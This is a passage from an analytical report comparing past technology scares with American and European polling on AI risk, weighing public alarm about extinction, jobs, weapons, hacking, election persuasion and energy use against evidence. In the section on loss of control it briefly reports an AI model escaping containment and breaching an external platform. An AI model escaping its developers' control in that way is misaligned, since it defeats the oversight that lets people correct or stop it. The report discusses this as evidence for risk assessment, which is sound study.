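Nor does either study explain why some mistakes last for decades. The histories in earlier sections have more to offer here, because they differ in how the alarm ended as well as in how it began. (The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, criticises Jared Diamond's *Collapse* for studying mainly societies that failed, which made it impossible to test what distinguished them from the survivors.)

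| | Nuclear power | Gene-splicing laboratories | GM crops in Europe | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Drugs after thalidomide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | Lasting overrestriction in some countries | Strict rules, soon loosened | Lasting restriction, probably too strict | Correction about 50 years late | Early limits, later tightened | Overdue rules, then costly delays that shrank |
| **Dread** | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | High |
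| **Unknown risk** | High, then falling | High | High | Low | High | High |
| **Early evidence of harm** | Good for accidents, poor for low doses | None | Weak | Suggestive | Good theory | Strong |
| **Could outsiders measure the harm?** | Not at low doses | Yes | Large effects only | Yes, but few tried before 1965 | Yes | Yes, in trials |
| **Benefit people could see** | Little, since other electricity is identical | Insulin, from 1982 | Almost none | Smoother engines | Convenient sprays, safe refrigerators | Large for the sick |
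| **Substitutes** | Often coal or gas | Few | Conventional crops | Existed, but cost more | Quick for sprays, slower for the rest | Often none |
| **Who paid for restriction** | People breathing smoke, electricity customers | Biologists | Farmers, and possibly malnourished children abroad | Mainly Ethyl and refiners | Producers, some with replacements to sell | Patients |
| **Trust in those who gave reassurance** | Low | Fairly high | Low | High for decades | Mixed | High in the FDA, lower in companies |
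| **Built-in review** | Rarely | Yes | Of products, but not of the law | No | Yes | Partly, from 1992 |

The ratings for dread and unknown risk are rough. They are based on the traits psychologists use, but nobody surveyed the public about most of these technologies when the alarm began.

A pattern in such a table can easily be luck. Suppose each outcome were simply good or bad, and each feature present or absent at random. A single feature would match all six outcomes, or be their exact opposite, once in 32 tries. With nine features, the chance that at least one would sort the cases perfectly is:

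1 − (31/32)⁹ = 25%

Filling in the table after the outcomes are known makes it even easier to find a pattern. The outcomes themselves are open to dispute. The European Environment Agency counts Europe's rules on GM organisms among its five examples of precautionary action, while critics see them as the leading case of overrestriction. The comparison can therefore rule out simple explanations better than it can prove a new one.

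### Dread predicts strict rules better than mistaken ones

Governments regulated all three of the most dreaded technologies strictly but regulated leaded petrol weakly for decades. This roughly fits the surveys of risk perception, although Europeans also restricted GM crops heavily despite dreading them less than nuclear power.

But dread was a poor guide to whether the alarm was right. Fear of drugs like thalidomide was fully justified. The feared laboratory epidemic never came, and people exaggerated the real danger of nuclear power. Hansen and Tickner also found few parallels among the reasons people had believed in their four false positives.

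Dread may still affect which kind of mistake a society makes. In a hypothetical example, there are 100 dreaded technologies and 100 that hardly anyone dreads, and 20 in each group are dangerous. If governments restrict 90% of the dangerous technologies and 40% of the harmless ones in the dreaded group, they restrict 32 harmless technologies and miss 2 dangerous ones. If they restrict only 50% of the dangerous technologies and 10% of the harmless ones in the other group, they restrict 8 harmless technologies and miss 10 dangerous ones. Whenever dread makes officials stricter with both safe and dangerous technologies, they restrict more harmless ones and miss fewer dangerous ones.

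Fear is also a poor explanation for how long rules last. Public alarm helped start many of these restrictions, but something else kept them in place. Most Americans favoured nuclear energy again by 1994, thirty years before Congress told the regulator to stop limiting it unnecessarily. Most Germans opposed the last reactor closures when they happened.

### Evidence, benefits and substitutes

Independent measurement better distinguishes the two kinds of case. Officials had reason to loosen the laboratory rules after experiments with mice and weakened bacteria, and measurements from aircraft over Antarctica gave governments grounds to tighten limits on CFCs. Lead stayed in petrol while industry paid for nearly all the research. Governments still spend little on looking for harm. According to the European Environment Agency, only around 3% of the EU's €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology,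 biotechnology and information technology over about two decades went to studying their possible hazards.

Measurement alone is not enough. Scientists had published more than 900 studies on GM crops by 2016, but Europe did not change its law until ten years later, and then only for gene-edited plants. A note in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making* cites an earlier conclusion that a lack of political will seemed to delay action more than a lack of trusted information did.

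Visible benefits encourage lenient rules, whether or not leniency is wise. AIDS patients who wanted drugs helped speed up approvals that had been too slow, while drivers who liked smooth engines had little reason to question leaded petrol. Trust also encourages leniency. It helped biologists persuade the public that their experiments were safe and Robert Kehoe persuade officials that lead was safe.

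A mistaken restriction may last longer when the product has substitutes, because people who lose little by giving it up seldom campaign to get it back. Hansen and Tickner point out that substitutes also make the mistake less harmful, since people lose so little.

Two artificial sweeteners illustrate this. In 1969, after rats fed a mixture of cyclamate and saccharin developed bladder tumours, the American government moved to ban cyclamate. Dieters and diabetics could switch to saccharin, and the protest was modest. When the FDA proposed banning saccharin in 1977, no similar sweetener was left on the American market. Angry consumers wrote to Congress, which suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress dropped the label in 2000. Cyclamate was still illegal in American food more than fifty years after the ban, although the EU allows it and reviewers for the FDA and the National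 Academy of Sciences concluded in the mid-1980s that it does not cause cancer by itself.

A worse substitute can do great harm without anyone campaigning against the restriction if nobody can identify the victims. This happened with coal smoke in Germany and, before AIDS, with delayed drugs in the United States.

### Why some rules outlast the evidence

Whether overrestriction lasts seems to depend most on what happens when officials do nothing. Inaction keeps a product off the market if the company needs permission to sell it, but not if the company can sell it until somebody proves harm.

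Regulators can be too slow both to approve good products and to acknowledge dangers, because an official in either position risks less by waiting. Critics of the FDA say that officials delay good products because they fear blame for bad ones. Hansen and Tickner cite the complaint that agencies avoid acknowledging a danger because the public would then expect them to act and industry would accuse them of causing hysteria. Without official action, leaded petrol stayed on sale for half a century, while new drugs, European GM crops and cyclamate stayed off the market. An American reactor that its owner had already paid for still needed a licence to start.

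The number of people who must agree to a change also matters, as the contrast between the NIH guidelines and Europe's GM rules showed. Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote. The treaty became stricter and the NIH guidelines became looser, but both changed to match the evidence within a few years.

A scheduled review can help, and Hansen and Tickner recommend including one in every precautionary decision. But governments may agree to reviews most easily when they already expect to cooperate, as they did over CFCs, so reviews probably explain only part of the success. Some reviews also require evidence that nobody can supply. California bans new reactors until there is a federal solution to nuclear waste, and the Philippine court wanted full certainty about Golden Rice.

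Rules that set limits are easier to correct than bans. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in cured meat, can form chemicals that cause cancer. The Department of Agriculture could have banned nitrites, but in 1978 it required bacon makers to use less of them and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the department starting to monitor bacon for the carcinogens, nearly all of it had no measurable amount. Officials could adjust the nitrite limit as they learned more. To reverse a ban, they would have had to persuade the public to accept a product they had called too dangerous to sell.

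Companies can also stubbornly defend harmful products. In the European Environment Agency's account, Tee Guidotti attributes this to "fear, denial and risk of loss", and argues that firms need room to change course. DuPont had that room with CFCs, but Ethyl did not with lead. Guidotti also suggests forgiving some past liabilities, which might speed up correction but would be unfair to people the product had already harmed.

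Some laws leave everyone involved worse off if no one acts. Congress wrote the 1992 drug-fee programme to expire after five years, and has renewed it every five years since. If Congress let it lapse, the FDA would lose money that pays many of its reviewers, and companies would wait longer for decisions. The agency and the industry therefore have to negotiate how fast reviews should be before each deadline.

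## How alarmed the public is about AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI and want companies to develop it more slowly, but hardly any of them choose a candidate because of it. So how alarmed they seem depends on what a poll measures.

### Concern and its trend

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American adults that chose people at random, either directly or through a panel. In every one, more people were negative about AI than positive. These are the results of three of them:

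| Survey in 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

Much of the difference comes from the middle answer. If Gallup and Quinnipiac were measuring the same opinion, removing that answer added 16 points to the negative side and 25 to the positive side. The people in between would then lean slightly towards thinking AI does more good, so it would be a mistake to count them as alarmed. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives and Gallup asked about AI more generally.

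Most people don't have strong feelings about AI, but those who do are mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey that Roser includes, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Pew has the longest of these series, and *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) brings it up to date. The share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share more excited than concerned fell by half, so the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Some of the change may come from wording. In 2021 Pew introduced the question by describing programs that learn to do things like recognise speech, which may have sounded harmless.

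Average concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64 and rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30.

Other survey questions show a different trend. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac's figure of 55% was 11 points higher than a year earlier. So alarm either levelled off in 2023 or dipped and came back. Gallup and Pew agree about young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expect more harm than good from AI rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

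### Volunteers, parties and other countries

Many polls on AI use volunteers. YouGov (2026) selects respondents from a panel that anyone can join, and CBS News (2026) worked with YouGov on an AI poll in May. Roser left out all opt-in polls because they can be badly wrong. One opt-in poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3% with a randomly recruited panel.

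Careless answers distort rare opinions much more than common ones. Suppose one respondent in ten picks between two answers at random. A view that 3% of people hold will then poll at 7.7%, but a view that 52% hold will poll at 51.8%. Opt-in polls are therefore probably not far wrong about whether most Americans are worried, unless the volunteers differ from other people in a relevant way, such as how much time they spend online.

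Older studies usually found that conservatives were more apprehensive about AI, according to the literature review in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026). That pattern has reversed. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

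Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* gives the clearest evidence that the parties have switched places. It reports an online survey of 5,154 volunteers in the summer of 2026. Since late 2024, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest had fallen from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans had risen from 45% to 56%. The overall figure hardly moved. The parties differed less about regulation, which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted to be strict. If the gap in confidence widens, people may start to judge the danger by party loyalty, as research on cultural cognition would predict.

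Americans are also more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. Some of the difference may be reasonable, since workers in countries with strong labour laws have less to fear from automation. But a catastrophe that crossed borders would threaten everyone, so if countries differ widely in how much they fear one, some must fear it too much or too little.

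### Before and after September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The theory of social amplification would predict a large effect, because a warning from an insider suggests that the people in charge do not have the technology under control.

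The surveys with random samples show little sign of a rise in public alarm about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. Two random samples of 1,400 people can easily differ by three or four points by chance, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed, but a rise of ten points would probably have shown up.

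Opinion about the pace of AI development also looks stable. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 64%, from a survey that the polling centre AP-NORC ran in late September. However, Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Excluding them, 75% of Pew's respondents thought the pace was too fast, which is more than in the later survey.

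YouGov, by contrast, reported in the middle of the surge that concerns were rising quickly. Both results could be right, because a warning about extinction may change how serious people think the risks are without changing what they expect from AI in their own lives. YouGov's volunteers may also follow the news more closely than other people do.

Warnings about AI may have made people more afraid, but they did not produce a majority for stopping its development. A poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. That 30% chose a conditional pause, and some of them might oppose a permanent ban.

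### What voters do about it

AI has very little salience, the pollsters' term for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. In early October, just after the surge in attention, the share of Americans naming inflation as their most important issue reached a new high (YouGov, 2026, *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue*). The economy came first in Pew's pre-election survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), and the leading issues in Gallup's were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

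After the midterm elections in November, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said that AI ranked last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when his firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, presents these answers and also reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centres.

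The two results can be reconciled. Someone choosing a member of Congress has to weigh AI against everything else, while someone voting on a ballot measure decides a single issue. A data centre is also a large building in a known location. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a pre-election poll in which 72% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their community.

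Votes against data centres also don't prove that people fear AI itself. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% of respondents said their biggest concern was higher electricity costs and 24% said blackouts, compared with 21% who said job losses. Many of these voters might have opposed another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, for the same reasons. Their votes could still slow AI development, whether or not AI is dangerous.

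*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, but they ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment.

When polled, people rate AI as a high risk and strongly support rules for it, but most of the time they pay it little attention. Politicians have little to lose by ignoring that kind of alarm. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public isn't paying attention, officials and organised interests mostly decide policy. Polls may therefore show overwhelming support for regulation for years before anything changes, and then an event that makes people care could change policy quickly.

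### Dread and familiarity

It is harder to say where AI belongs on the map of dread risk and unknown risk, because few researchers have asked people to rate it on the original traits alongside other hazards. Rafe and colleagues describe AI as typically high in novelty and low in controllability, but they take this from earlier work. What they measured was how opinions cluster. Using answers from 5,255 Americans in a Pew survey, they sorted people into four groups by their pattern of answers to nine questions about AI:

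| Group | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% |

The researchers chose the group names, and someone in the Extreme Alarm group may not be worried enough to lose sleep. Groups that were more concerned about AI also considered local driving hazards, such as speeding and drunk drivers, more serious. Some of the alarm about AI that polls record may therefore come from a general tendency to see danger, which would exist whatever the technology did.

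A 2025 German study by Philipp Brauner and colleagues is closer to the older surveys. About 1,100 people rated 71 possible developments in AI for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Average ratings of risk and benefit accounted for nearly all the differences in how people valued the developments, and likelihood made no significant difference. Averaging makes such results look stronger than they are, but this one is consistent with the probability neglect Sunstein described.

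Ordinary polls suggest that AI would score high on dread. Eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a government priority, and 73% told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Using AI is not always voluntary either, since 31% of workers in the Rutgers survey said their job required it. The score would still depend on what people had in mind. They would probably rate a homework helper more like an X-ray and a machine that nobody can switch off more like a nuclear reactor.

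Americans are using AI more, but they may overestimate how well they understand it. Rutgers researchers found that the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, and that 27% used one every day. According to Gallup, 70% considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI. But when the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, no better than guessing. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics.

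Worry about AI has not fallen as more people use it. Fox News found in December 2025 that the share of voters using AI at least monthly had risen six points in six months, while the share who were extremely or very worried had risen seven points in two years. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all adults, which implies about 51% of adults who don't use AI daily. These surveys can't show whether starting to use AI would change how worried a person is, because people who dislike it may avoid it.

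This is less surprising given Fox-Glassman and Weber's results, which count against the idea that novelty is what frightens people. They compared different hazards in a single year, so the pattern may not describe how opinion of one technology changes over time, though nuclear power also stayed frightening as it became familiar. Using a chatbot teaches people little about the future systems that many of them fear.

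Sokolowska and Rey's results suggest that seeing a benefit may matter more than familiarity. AI use has grown while enthusiasm for it has shrunk. Among Americans under 30, the share more excited than concerned fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Some of them may use AI because an employer or competition with classmates leaves them little choice, which would not give them much reason to like it.

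### Experiments on what moves alarm

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about present problems such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more than catastrophe in every group. However, participants read only a few headlines, so the experiments can't rule out that years of such coverage would crowd out other subjects in newspapers or parliaments.

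Longer exposure to arguments about AI risk also had a modest effect. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University and then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a physicist there. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report asking the audience, before and after the event, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% gave the same answer both times.

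People who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | −4 points |

Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, so the last row means very little. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI and extinction, and no comparison group heard a different one. Another 40 people answered the first survey but could not be matched to the second. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise would be about 4 points instead of 6. The speaker also helped write the study. Even so, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that warnings have their largest effect on people hearing the case for the first time, a group that will shrink as coverage grows.

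The Seismic Foundation wanted to know which messages would make people act. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work there, say they want to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

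The method only ranks the 18 messages against one another. Those about jobs came first and those about extinction came last, but the ranking would have been the same whether all 18 messages moved people to act or none did. Participants didn't have to sign a petition or call a politician. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

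Trippenbach and colleagues think the danger of extinction is real, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because they expect those subjects to create demand for rules that would also reduce the larger risks. They note that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news broke of suicides linked to chatbots, and they call such stories relevant "regardless of how common they may be". This strategy is close to the deliberate availability cascade that Kuran and Sunstein described. It may work, but the public's alarm would depend on how vivid the stories are, and the resulting rules might protect teenagers from chatbots while doing little about the loss of control over AI that worried the campaigners.

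## Alarm about AI compared with the evidence, danger by danger

People can worry too much about one danger of AI and too little about another, so no single answer covers alarm about AI as a whole. Survey results also depend on how the question is asked. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in May and June 2026 for the probability that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median AI expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. Yet three months later 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

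So the public looks calmer than the experts on one question and very alarmed on the other. The answers are compatible, because people can worry a lot about a disaster they think is unlikely.

### Loss of control and extinction

Of the 73%, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, as Quinnipiac University reported. Only 11% were not concerned at all.

In the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in October 2023, the median answer to one question was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. If the chance of extinction alone were 5%, the expected toll among people alive today would be about 400 million deaths. Even at 0.1%, it would be 8 million. Being somewhat concerned is a mild response to either figure, so the poll result is an overshoot only if the danger is close to zero, which some experts think it is.

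The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress (AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

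There is some direct evidence that developers can lose control of a model. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident makes the first steps toward a loss-of-control catastrophe more believable. But escaping from a test is much easier than defeating every human effort to switch a system off, and nobody knows how to estimate the probability of the second from the probability of the first.

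We therefore cannot say whether people are concerned to the right degree. It is easier to judge whether they pay enough attention. If the chance is anywhere near 5%, the issue was getting too little attention in November 2026, when it drove the votes of 1% of Americans.

### Jobs

In Pew's surveys, 56% of Americans but only 25% of AI experts were highly concerned about AI leading to job losses, Pew's Eileen Yam told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025. In France, 62% of people think AI puts jobs at risk, according to the French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026).

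Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records covering millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

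The 19% is relative to employment in less exposed jobs, and it is easy to misread as an absolute fall. If employment in the less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen from 100 to about 89. If the less exposed jobs had grown to 123 instead, employment in the exposed ones would hardly have fallen.

Something other than AI may explain part of the gap. Other researchers found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. That is suspiciously early, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Interest rates were also rising then, and technology companies were cutting back after a hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to account for such causes by comparing workers within the same firm. This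 removes the effects of anything that hit a whole firm, but not those of a decision to hire fewer junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and it found that youth hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI. If hiring fell by 25% in exposed jobs and 10% in the others, AI could explain the extra 15 points, but blaming it for all 25 would overstate its effect.

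The fear that AI is already destroying jobs on a large scale goes beyond this evidence. Young people have better reason to worry. Between 2023 and 2026, general concern about AI rose among Americans under 30 and fell among those aged 50 to 64. This roughly fits the payroll records, though Pew did not ask whether jobs were the reason.

Fear about the next decade is harder to assess. In a survey of some 7,000 French firms, Genre and Parpais found that employers expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years. Employers can describe their own plans, but they know little about what AI will be able to do by then.

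### Weapons and hacking

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

The best experiment on biological weapons is reassuring, though limited. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some could use AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group.

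That is only about nine people in all, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled the results for separate tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely. The trial also used models from the middle of 2025, now well out of date, and did not test what a trained biologist could do with AI.

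Specialists' forecasts are less reassuring than the trial's results. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities. Over ten years, the risk would be 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. One of the abilities was matching a leading team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems. The results from Hong's novices suggest that a model can do well on such a test without helping beginners much in the lab, so 1.5% may be too high for that ability alone. Nobody can yet say whether public alarm about biological weapons is too high or too low.

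Hacking leaves more of a record. Losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Much of that was fraud that needed no AI, and the total doesn't show how much AI added. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, a difference of $24 billion.

Public alarm about AI hacking may well be too low. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. The public thought a major AI disaster about half as likely as forecasters did, and when forecasters explained why they expected one, they most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

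### Deception in politics

The public and experts largely agree about the danger of false information. In Pew's 2025 report, 66% of Americans and 70% of AI experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. An older survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*, found that 67% of experts expected AI's effect on politics and elections to be mostly negative, compared with 51% of the public.

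Fake videos get most of the attention. Fortune reported that by 11 October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI for the American midterm campaigns, and that more than 70% did not disclose the use of AI. But this count doesn't measure whether the videos changed any votes, and some used AI only to replace stock footage.

Experiments have found larger effects from conversation. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. In experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made chatbots more persuasive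 also tended to make them less accurate.

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. A campaign would first have to persuade voters to do that, although people already ask chatbots about the news. Alarm about fake videos looks somewhat high for the harm measured so far, while alarm about persuasive chatbots may be too low. Nobody can judge the overall effect on elections until researchers can measure it outside an experiment.

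### Electricity and water

In September 2025, about four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment. Fewer said the same about meat production or air travel.

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than 2% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for part of that. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities causing roughly three quarters of the increase. The agency had estimated in 2025 that electricity for data centres produced about 0.5% of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Aviation produces about 2.5%, and livestock accounts for about 12% of all greenhouse gas emissions. People are therefore wrong to rank AI above aviation and livestock as a danger to the climate today, though data centres are growing much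 faster than the number of cattle.

Water is a similar case. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023. The country's golf courses use roughly thirty times as much. But the power stations that supplied the data centres consumed another 211 billion gallons, and with that included, golf courses use only about twice as much. A single large data centre can also strain the water supply of a town in a dry region.

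The fear of higher electricity bills is better founded. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to secure enough generating capacity. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of that capacity for the year beginning in June 2025. That is about $140 for each person served, although businesses pay part of it. Alarm about global electricity and water supplies looks too high, but alarm about local bills looks about right where data centres are straining the grid's capacity.

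### What happens when experts are the yardstick

Researchers can check opinions about jobs and electricity against records. For the more speculative dangers, they often compare the public's views with experts' views instead. The most detailed comparison is *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), which a journal published in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*.

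Researchers gave the 71 scenarios from the German survey described earlier to 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany and the Netherlands, and compared their answers with those of 1,100 members of the public. Each person rated 15 random scenarios, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to 100. On average, the public saw more risk than the experts did (35 versus 19) and less benefit (−5 versus 15).

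| In ten years, AI… | Likelihood (experts) | Likelihood (public) | Risk (experts) | Risk (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 | 46 | 49 |
| controls what messages we receive | 65 | 52 | 65 | 56 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

Experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would escape control or destroy humanity, but more likely that criminals would misuse it. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so differences of around ten points could easily be due to chance. The gaps of 42 and 56 points in the first two rows are too large to be explained that way.

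Brauner and colleagues then worked out how each group combined risk and benefit into an overall judgement:

public: value = −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

experts: value = −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

The public's average overall judgement of AI was −20 and the experts' was −4. The two groups disagreed because they expected different things from AI. In the study's best-known result, the public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and experts gave it about a third. But putting the public's own ratings of risk and benefit into the experts' formula still gives −20, so the different weights explain almost none of the gap. Comparing how the groups weighed risk and benefit cannot show whose expectations were right.

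One reason to trust the experts is that they know about problems users rarely see. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans realistic stories about a fictional chatbot. People readily noticed failures in the chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often missed dangers that came from how developers collected data or released the product. Experts should notice more of those dangers, but that doesn't mean they can forecast the behaviour of systems that nobody has built.

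### Why the experts disagree about extinction

The 5% figure is the median answer in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. If nine researchers said 5% and one said 100%, the median would be 5% and the mean 14.5%.

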